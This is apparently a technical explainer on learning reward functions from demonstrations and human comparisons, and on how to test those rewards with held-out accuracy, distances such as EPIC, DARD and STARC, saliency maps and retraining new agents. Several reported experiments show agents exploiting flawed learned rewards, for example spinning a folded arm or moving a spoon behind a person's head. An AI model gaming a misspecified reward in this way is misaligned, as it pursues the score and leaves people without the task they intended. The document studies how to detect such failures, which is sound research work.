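Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this mechanism as a reason rewards learned from demonstrations fail when dynamics change. Their remedy is to make the reward depend only on the current state. In the example, both routes pass through S, so a state-only reward can match the comparisons only by giving B one point more than A, a difference that still holds when the moves swap.

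Their method trains two parts against each other. A classifier tries to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent adjusts its policy to make this harder. The classifier scores each step with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], where π(a | s) is the agent's own probability of taking that action. The function h has the form of a potential and absorbs the shaping. After training, the designer keeps g as the learned reward and discards h. Without this split, f ends up as the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in that state. Using the advantage as a reward tells a new agent to repeat the demonstrator's moves.

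Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward learned this way works under all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and chains of links connect all the states in the training environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. A grid in which the agent must move at every step fails this condition. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, each step changes the colour, so links only join squares of the same colour. If the agent can stay in place by pushing against an edge, the edge square is linked to its neighbours, which connects the two colours.

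In random worlds with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the dynamics changed, the best policy under this learned reward was also optimal under the true one, while the best policy under a reward learned on states and actions did little better than acting at random. In a second test, the reward was learned in a small maze where the agent had to pass a wall through a gap on the left, and the gap was then moved to the right. Only the state-only version consistently led new agents to the goal. The alternatives rewarded the old path, which the wall now blocked.

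The gains were smaller on a four-legged simulated robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, an agent trained on the state-only reward crawled forward on its remaining two legs and averaged 130 over five runs. An agent trained on the true reward averaged 316. The restriction lowered performance on a simulated running task with no shift, where the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

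A state-only reward cannot represent a dislike of an action itself, such as pushing a box when walking around it leads to the same place. It also would not have helped in the corridor, because the state there includes both the agent's cell and the tile's, so "on the tile" and "in cell 5" are both state-only rewards.

### Learning from more than one environment

A learned reward is harder to transfer when actions have random outcomes and the reward can depend on those outcomes. Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time and slips otherwise, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of −1 for succeeding and +9 for slipping also averages 0, and demonstrations reveal only such averages. If the chance of slipping rises to 20%, the move averages 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1. With −100 and +900, it would average 100. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the outcome probabilities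 change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. This applies only to rewards that depend on the next state, which is another reason to restrict what the reward can depend on.

The designer can also collect demonstrations under several sets of dynamics. In the swap example, comparisons of whole routes before and after the swap would rule out the bad reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study demonstrators who act with some randomness in tasks that never end. In that setting, demonstrations from one environment determine the reward up to potential shaping. If a constant is the only shaping that fits both environments, adding demonstrations from a second determines the reward up to a constant, which doesn't change the best behavior in such tasks.

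That condition is enough only with perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one of which has a true reward of 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the demonstrator acts at random and any preference between the states fits, including the reverse of the true one. In the second environment, actions have a very slight effect. The formal condition now holds, but the reversed reward still fits almost perfectly. That reward performs badly in a third environment, where actions have a large effect.

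Their guarantee therefore depends on how different the two environments are. Demonstrations from each environment narrow the possible rewards to a flat sheet, and the true reward lies where the two sheets cross. If the sheets are almost parallel, a small error in either sheet moves the crossing a long way. The possible loss grows with 1 / sin²(θ/2), where θ is an angle between the sheets, so reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes the guarantee about 90 times weaker. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a gridworld with demonstrators in north and east winds. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions. The constants in the guarantee tend to be large, so it may require far more accurate demonstrations than a designer needs in practice.

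Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration, picking the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. Given 100 random mazes with the same three goals, this active learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave room to move, the demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than the others.

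Choosing well among the available environments cannot supply information that none of them contains. Villin and colleagues prove that part of the loss in a new environment shrinks with more demonstrations, while the rest does not, because it comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. If every maze on the list has the tile in cell 5, the corridor's ambiguity remains.

### When people judge decisions

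All the calculations with comparisons so far assume that judges add up rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge by regret instead. If so, a learner that assumes summed reward recovers the advantage and treats it as a reward.

In an unchanged environment, this mistake does little harm. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises total advantage always picks the best action. Knox and colleagues point out that the advantage is the true reward shaped by a potential equal to the best return available from each state. They suggest this is why the standard method works well even though it describes people poorly.

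Estimation errors are more dangerous because if the estimate for the best action is slightly above 0 in some states, stepping right and then back left may earn a small positive total, and an undiscounted agent can gain by repeating the loop forever instead of finishing. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend treating the learned function as an advantage function and taking the highest-valued action in each state, with no further training.

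Both uses fail when the layout changes. In the swap example, a regret-based judge would lead the learner to assign −1 to moving left from S and 0 to moving right and to both exits. When the moves swap, the route through A scores 0 and the route through B scores −1, so the agent goes to A. One-step comparisons no longer reveal the error, because the judge's answers depend on where the moves used to lead.

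Ranking two segments by regret is the same as ranking them by summed reward if actions have deterministic outcomes and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Comparing whole routes therefore avoids confusing the two but doesn't determine the shaping, while one-step comparisons determine the shaping but allow the confusion. A designer who doesn't know whether the judges use regret or summed reward could compare whole routes and also make the reward depend only on the state.

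Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a grid in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for the goal. One short segment may collect more points than another but make less progress towards the goal. The team tried showing people each segment's summed reward or regret, training people to judge by one of these, and rewording the question. The first two made answers fit the intended model closely. Showing the numbers requires already knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. In a follow-up, people trained for one of the models did not apply it in a new domain, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording is the easiest option, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

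Steering judges towards summed reward makes sense if the layout is going to change, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether this helps the learned reward transfer to the new one.

### Wrong assumptions about how people act

Learning from demonstrations also requires a model of how behaviour follows from a reward. The usual models assume that people act optimally, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that people discount the future along a different curve from the standard one and are often sensitive to risk.

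Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how much error a wrong model can cause in the learned reward, even when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. They measured error on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

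If the learner misjudges how random the demonstrator's choices are, it still recovers the right ranking of policies. But even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. This holds for all the standard models. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that the assumption of perfect optimality is the most fragile of them and tolerates no misspecification.

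An appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains the result for discounting with a three-state example, in which an agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for the last step of the detour and 0 for every other step, and the demonstrator takes the detour. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could infer +90 for the first step of the detour and −99 for the second. The total is 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward. If the correct factor is 0.92, the learned total is 90 − 0.92 × 99 = −1.08, and an agent that uses this reward takes the direct route.

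Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Someone who barely prefers one tile to another goes to each about half the time, so a tiny error in the recorded frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. Excluding very small rewards does not solve this, because a large reward can consist mostly of shaping and reflect only a slight preference.

Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to infer preferences reliably from behaviour. But their results concern the worst case, where a single badly chosen pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. A learner that favours simple or small rewards would be unlikely to infer +90 and −99 where 0 and 1 fit. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still included. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement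 Learning* also describes 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them.

Learning the model of behaviour from the same demonstrations as the reward does not solve this problem. Someone who wants the tile and pursues it acts exactly like someone who wants to avoid the tile and always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out degenerate explanations like the second.

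Simulated judges and demonstrators usually behave as the learner's model assumes, so a tester has to introduce a mismatch to see these problems. For example, the tester can give the demonstrator a discount factor of 0.92 while the learner assumes 0.9, or base the judge's answers on regret, and then check whether the learned reward still ranks routes correctly in the changed layout.

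## Inspecting the learned reward before any agent uses it

A tester can compute the learned reward for any transition (a state, an action and the next state), which exposes many faults before anyone trains an agent. In rough order of effort, the tester can measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, compute a distance to the true reward, map which inputs affect the output, and write test transitions by hand.

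### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Before fitting the reward, the tester sets aside some comparisons, perhaps one in ten, and afterwards counts how often the learned reward gives the higher total to the segment that the judge preferred. A low score suggests too little data, a network that has memorised its examples, or a programming error. It can also reflect a noisy judge. If every pair differed by 1 in true reward, a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would agree with the true reward only 73% of the time.

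A high score is weaker evidence, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same levels as the training comparisons. In the five-cell corridor with the tile always in cell 5, a reward for the tile and a reward for cell 5 get identical scores. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes learned rewards that had 93% to 98% test accuracy but produced poor policies. The check is much more useful when the held-out comparisons come from the levels where the agent will work.

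People can also rank whole trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's states and actions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses such rankings to compute a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, and the learned reward agrees with the person on P pairs of trajectories and disagrees on Q, the score is (P − Q) / (P + Q). It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

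In one example, a reward function gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car, though a person would probably prefer the parked car. Safe driving, parking, crashing and the 90% mix make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on one, for a score of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

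The coefficient does not require a true reward. Muslimani and colleagues tested it in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent must find food and water. Scores from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores from 1,200. They also asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients.

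*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of training agents, partly to save computation and partly because the coefficient reflects how a reward ranks all trajectories, including poor ones. But an agent looks for the behaviour the reward ranks highest, so a single error at the top can matter more than everything below it. If a learned reward ranks 100 trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, it puts 99 of the 4,950 pairs in the wrong order and still scores 0.96, yet an agent trained on it would aim for the worst behaviour.

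A good score on one task is also poor evidence that a method works well in general. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five methods on three simulated movement tasks, and the coefficients ranged from −0.01 to 0.88. The method that scored 0.88 on a running task scored only 0.35 on making a humanoid stand.

### Distance to the true reward

A gridworld tester usually knows the true reward, but subtracting it from the learned one gives a misleading result. Harmless changes, such as doubling the reward or adding potential shaping, can make the difference large. Conversely, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

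Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores these harmless differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation has three steps. The first converts each reward to a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E means the average over two states, S and S′, and an action, A, all drawn independently at random. The added terms are the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the average reward overall.

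Let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term of the formula, γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third and γm − γ²m to the fourth. These add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same standard form.

The second step samples transitions and computes the Pearson correlation, ρ, between the two standard forms. Correlation ignores scale and constant differences. The third step converts it to a distance:

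D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Both candidate rewards in the corridor depend only on the state after the step. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that for such rewards the first step of EPIC only subtracts a constant, so the tester can correlate the raw rewards. Suppose the sampled steps end in each of the five cells equally often, and the tile is in cell 5 half of the time and in cell 1 otherwise. Each reward equals 1 on 20% of the steps, and both equal 1 on the 10% of steps where the agent arrives in cell 5 and the tile is there. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06 and each variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so ρ = 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375 and D = √(0.625 / 2) = 0.56.

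Other choices of sample give very different distances between the same two rewards:

| Position of the tile in the sampled steps | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always cell 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 5 in 99% of steps, cell 1 in the rest | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Cell 5 or cell 1, equally often | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| Each of the five cells, equally often | 0 | 0.71 |
| Always cell 1 | −0.25 | 0.79 |

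A tester who samples only from the training levels gets a distance of 0 and no warning. Gleave and colleagues showed the same weakness in a simulated maze with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of a wall, where it was higher than the reward at the real goal. The distance was 0.017 with transitions from a random agent and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, because both rarely went near that state. It was 0.397 with transitions from a mixture of the two, which got around the wall and then wandered. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend samples that cover all plausible transitions.

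With good coverage, EPIC can detect errors that have no effect in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff detours along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas training an agent on each reward with a dry floor would reveal no difference.

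Gleave and colleagues also proved that the distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the learned reward perfectly:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy visits a transition more often than that transition appears in the sample. The bound holds under any dynamics but can be extremely loose. The corridor has 25 states and two actions, so even with uniform sampling K could be as high as 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250. With γ = 0.9, the number multiplying ‖R‖ and D would then be 200,000. If the sample never includes a transition that one of the best policies uses, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

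### When the distance misleads

EPIC includes transitions that can't happen in the current environment so that it covers any possible dynamics. If the tile stays still in the five-by-five grid, there are 625 ordered pairs of agent positions, but only 96 are possible steps, counting those where the agent pushes against an edge. The rest would require teleporting, and a network fitted only to real steps gives them more or less arbitrary values.

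Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, showed how much impossible transitions can distort the EPIC distance between two rewards. They built a reward that equalled a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.64, close to that of an unrelated reward, although agents trained on it did well. Their alternative, DARD, samples next states from a model of the environment and gave a distance of 0.

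The difference also affected real learned rewards. On a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward fitted to preferences as slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165) than one fitted to numerical labels (0.182). But agents trained on the first reward earned 32.8, while those trained on the second earned 82.3, so EPIC's ranking was wrong. DARD ranked the two correctly, but it assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same, so it can't be used to test whether a reward still works after a large change in them. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards.

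Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, STARC, that also use the dynamics. They proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. EPIC has neither guarantee by that measure. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for one STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC suits a known shift because a tester can compute it with the dynamics of the test environment. EPIC makes more sense when the change in dynamics is unknown, provided that the reward's values on unfamiliar transitions are meaningful.

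None of these distances predicts behaviour perfectly. McKinney and colleagues found that, in a 10 × 10 grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of training, but new agents trained on the learned reward did not do noticeably worse.

A tester without a true reward can still measure the distances between several learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct because several methods produced it. That argument is weak if all the methods used the same data. Ten rewards fitted to the corridor with a fixed tile could agree closely and all be wrong about the cell.

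### Drawing the reward

In a small grid, the tester can draw the whole reward as a heatmap, with a colour for each possible move out of each cell. This can show where the error is, which a distance does not. Shaping can make the heatmap unreadable. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) removes the shaping by searching for the potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward, for example one that is close to zero on most transitions.

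Jenner and Gleave added random shaping to the reward in a 10 × 10 grid with one goal, and this method recovered something close to the original picture. Rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy after the method was applied. Shaping could not account for that noise, so they concluded that these rewards probably contained real errors.

When the input is an image, there are too many possible inputs to draw them all. A sensitivity map, also called a saliency map, covers one transition at a time. The tester computes how much the reward would change after a tiny change to each pixel, then colours each pixel by the size of that effect. The map indicates which parts of the image affect the reward, but the tester still has to guess the rule that relates them to it.

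### A reward for seeing no goal

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) combined sensitivity maps with hand-made transitions. Its gridworld consisted of greyscale images of 11 × 11 pixels. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering the goal block, and 0 otherwise. In the CoinFlipGoal level, the block appeared at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner at the start of each episode.

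A network learned to predict the true reward on transitions from an expert agent, given one image from before each step and one from after it. This was easier than learning from people because the training labels were exact numbers with no mistakes.

The correct rule finds the goal blocks in the first image and gives a reward of 1 if the agent covers one of them in the second. But the sensitivity maps showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image, which cannot by itself show where a covered block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

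In CoinFlipGoal the two rules agree because there is only one block, and it disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it, so held-out transitions from the same level would not have distinguished the rules. Michaud and colleagues instead tested their guess on handmade transitions that could not occur in the level.

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
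| Two goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results fit the guess exactly. The third differs from the guess's prediction of 0, so the guess was still too simple. Michaud and colleagues describe the network as giving negative reward when goal blocks are present, which also explains why the output falls far below zero when there are many blocks.

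They then built a level called TwoGoals, with a block in each of the two corners. In this level, the learned reward was about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative instead of 0 at other times. Yet agents trained on it in TwoGoals earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

The likely reason is that the learned reward still scored reaching a goal higher than not reaching one, and its small penalty on every other step encouraged the agent to hurry. The hand-made transitions correctly showed that the learned rule was wrong, but a tester who rejected the reward because of them would have been wrong about this level.

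Michaud and colleagues also imagined a level in which the same reward would fail because an object removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. With no block visible, the learned reward would be about 1, so an agent trained on it would head for the object and earn a true return of 0. If the episode continued, the agent could collect that false reward at every later step. The researchers did not build this level, but they had already measured the reward of about 1 in their test with no goal block.

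TwoGoals and the imagined level differ in whether the error changes which behaviour scores best. A tester can't determine this from a sensitivity map or a single test transition. A harmless rescaling would look like a huge change, while swapping the values of the best and second-best states might redirect the agent but look minor. A tester can get closer to finding out by comparing complete routes in the new layout, such as one to a goal and one to the object that removes the goals.

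The same paper reports another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. The sensitivity maps highlighted the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the maps highlighted the ball. Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier but not useless. Agents trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746, respectively.

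### Choosing the test transitions

When the true reward is known and the grid is small, a program can check the learned reward in every state. In the five-by-five grid, it can check all 625 states with each of the four actions almost instantly. This would expose a reward that favors the top-right corner rather than the tile, even if the tile was in that corner in every training comparison. However, the check covers only the states the tester thought to include, so it would leave out an object that removes goals unless the tester had thought of one.

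Writing good tests by hand takes time and some idea of what might be wrong. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated part of the work in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. Their program takes a stretch of the agent's behaviour and searches for a different continuation from one of its states. It favours alternatives that are similar to the original but receive a very different reward, so that a person can see what made the difference. The search uses a policy trained for the learned reward, and their reward-learning method already produces such a policy.

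To measure how informative these pairs were, Wehner and colleagues trained a second neural network, standing in for a person, on 800 of them. Its predictions of the reward on unseen pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual values. Some of the error may come from the learned reward itself, which often gave different values to apparently similar situations. The researchers tested only one learned reward and no human users, so it is unclear how much the pairs would help a person find a fault.

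Recent work applies the same logic to reward models for language models, where a tester cannot list every input. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) take two answers to the same question and ask a language model why one scored higher. They then add the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

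GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He et al. then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Because most explanations still failed at least one test, a tester should treat a plausible account of what a reward responds to as a guess until an edit confirms it.

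## Training a new agent on the learned reward

Inspecting a learned reward can reveal an error without showing whether the error changes what an agent does. A more direct test, called relearning, is to train a new agent on the reward and see how it behaves. Ibarz and colleagues spent half a page on this test in their 2018 paper on Atari games. McKinney and colleagues devoted a whole study to it, because most work on reward learning reports only the performance of the agent that trained alongside the reward.

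A designer who needs only the original agent can throw the reward away after training. McKinney and colleagues argue that in this case the method has in effect learned a policy, and the reward was just an aid to training it. The reward is worth keeping if it can train other agents, such as one with a better algorithm or one that must work in a different layout.

### How to run the test

1. Freeze the learned reward, along with any constants that rescale its output. From here on, nobody collects comparisons or refits the reward.
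2. Train a new agent on the frozen reward, starting from random parameters. In a small grid, a program can calculate the best policy instead.
3. Score the new agent by the true reward, which it never receives in training.
4. Score the original agent in the same way.
5. Train a reference agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps. Compute the returns of the new agent and the reference agent under both rewards.
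6. Repeat with several new agents for each learned reward, and with several rewards learned in independent runs.

Researchers can judge a new agent's score by comparing it with a reference agent's. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023), new agents trained from scratch in a simulated maze earned about 74% as much as agents trained on the true reward, while an agent acting at random earned almost nothing. The learned reward had clearly captured much of the task, but not all of it.

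The reference agent also helps to show why a new agent has a low true return. If the new agent's learned return is higher than the reference agent's, the learned reward ranks the worse behaviour higher, so the reward is wrong. If it is lower, the learned reward ranks the two agents correctly, and the new agent failed to find the better behaviour. Tien and colleagues saw the second case in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Their new agent earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the reference agent, and a learned return of 191, against 816. Better training might have fixed that result without any change to the reward.

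In a gridworld, an exact solver removes this uncertainty because it finds the highest-scoring behaviour, however hard that is to reach by trial and error. It is also a harsher test of the learned reward, since an ordinary new agent may never reach a cell with a falsely high reward.

The last step needs both kinds of repetition. Training five agents on one learned reward shows how much the outcome depends on chance in training, but a fault in that reward can affect all five. Measuring how often the method produces such a fault requires learning new rewards from new runs.

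To test a distribution shift, the tester runs the same steps in the training layout and in the changed one.

### Why the original agent can look good

The original agent and the reward train together, so each changes in response to the other. If the learned reward for a cell is too high and the agent starts going there, the next comparisons include that cell and the next fit lowers its value. This corrects the reward only in cells that the agent still visits, so errors elsewhere can remain.

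A new agent starts by moving more or less at random, so it passes through many states that the original agent had long since stopped visiting. It needs the learned reward to guide it out of those states. The original agent may have learned to leave them from an earlier version of the reward, which no longer exists.

### False rewards in the outside room

McKinney and colleagues showed this in "stay inside", a two-room grid of 20 × 20 cells with a doorway two cells wide. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10. Each learned reward was trained on 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments. A tenth of the comparisons used segments from an agent acting at random, and the rest used segments from the original agent.

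The reward was a small neural network that received each cell as a separate label, with no information about which cells are neighbours. Its value estimates for cells in the rarely visited outside room therefore had little basis, and some were higher than any in the inside room.

The researchers then calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward. Some of the new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

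McKinney and colleagues removed the failures by using an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. They put the networks' outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. Across 20 seeds, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding original agent. The original agents performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so testing only them would not have shown its benefit.

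Averaging works because the five networks tend to make different errors in unfamiliar cells. Suppose the outside room has 200 such cells, and each network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will average about 2.7 for a single network and 1.2 for the mean of five. If the best inside cell scores 2 points more than a typical outside cell, a single network will almost always wrongly score some outside cell higher, while the ensemble almost never will.

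The calculation fails if the networks share an error, because averaging would not remove it. This could happen in the corridor with a fixed tile. The evidence for ensembles here comes from a single grid with a simple reward, and McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

### Longer training and worse rewards

In their HalfCheetah experiments, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each run still collected 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds, so the agent trained for 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and about 160,000 in the longest. The researchers learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward, or 50 per setting.

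Longer training improved the original agents, but new agents trained on the learned rewards got worse. A designer who judged the method by its original agents would have chosen the setting that produced the worst rewards.

The comparisons suggest a reason. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the segments showed skilled running with a high true reward. With 1 million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward from the longer run closely fitted the differences between good segments but captured little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new agent needs first. They did not test this, for instance by adding poor segments to the longer run's data.

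In the 10 × 10 grid, longer training had raised the EPIC distance, but it did not significantly increase failures, and new agents did slightly better than the original ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a gradual decline is unlikely in grids because either the original agent finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, and a new agent matches it, or the original agent explores too little and reward learning fails completely. Experiments in grids may therefore miss this type of failure, although the two-room grid revealed another.

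### Accurate rewards that train poor agents

Tien and colleagues tested reward learning under much easier conditions. They replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones instead of relying on one agent to supply the behaviour. The resulting behaviour ranged from random movement to success. Their largest dataset had 52,326 error-free comparisons for each task, and the reward network's input included everything that the true reward depended on.

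In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. The table compares new agents with reference agents, with results averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return, new / reference | True return, new / reference | Success, new / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
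| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the new agent above the reference agent, so the fault was in the reward. It had learned to rank the kinds of behaviour in the dataset but gave even higher scores to behaviour that the dataset did not contain. In Reacher, for example, the new agent folded the arm and spun it very fast. The comparisons included folded arms, which the reward correctly ranked below successful reaches, but no arm spinning at that speed. In the data, faster movement came with slightly higher true reward, and the new agent took this pattern to an extreme.

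In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in one direction almost always brought it closer. The learned reward therefore tracked how far the spoon had moved in that direction instead of its distance from the mouth, and was highest when the spoon had gone past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The dataset was less varied than its 52,326 comparisons suggest, because Tien and colleagues produced them by comparing every possible pair from 324 trajectories (324 × 323 / 2). The 1,770 test comparisons came from 60 trajectories generated in the same way. Comparing more pairs from the same trajectories would give the learner more information about how they rank, but none about a spoon behind the head.

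Adding fresh comparisons during training also failed to fix the problem. In each round of a preliminary test, the researchers took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test accuracy remained high but true performance remained poor. The learning loop is therefore not guaranteed to correct the problem, even when the judge sees what the agent is doing.

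### What made the rewards worse

Tien and colleagues next changed one part of the setup at a time. Some inputs, such as the speed of the arm's joints in Reacher, have no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the new agents, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added more of them back. Removal did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

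Larger networks did not reliably help. Only the feeding task with the largest dataset improved steadily with network size. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents visited while training on these rewards (0.707 against 0.598).

Errors by the judge had a similar effect. A simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry formula mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with an error-free judge, but the new agents did far worse. The theoretical result that such mistakes help to determine a reward assumes unlimited data covering every possible segment, whereas these datasets were limited and did not cover every segment.

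Leaving relevant information out of the reward network's input did the most obvious damage. When the input left out the food, new agents brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and they succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had full information. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, which suggests that the reward network needed this information but the policy did not.

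A useful feature can also be too hard for the network to work out from its inputs. The scratching task requires contact that moves along the skin without too much force, and the network received all the measurements needed to recognise this. New agents still failed with more data, larger networks and no distractors. Their performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

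Recent work on robots points to the same weakness. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that told successful from failed trajectories with 95% average accuracy over ten tasks, but warns that such accuracy does not ensure a useful training signal. In an example from *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for data on bad behaviour, several reward models gave high scores to a robot that showed signs of progress while behaving in a way people would reject.

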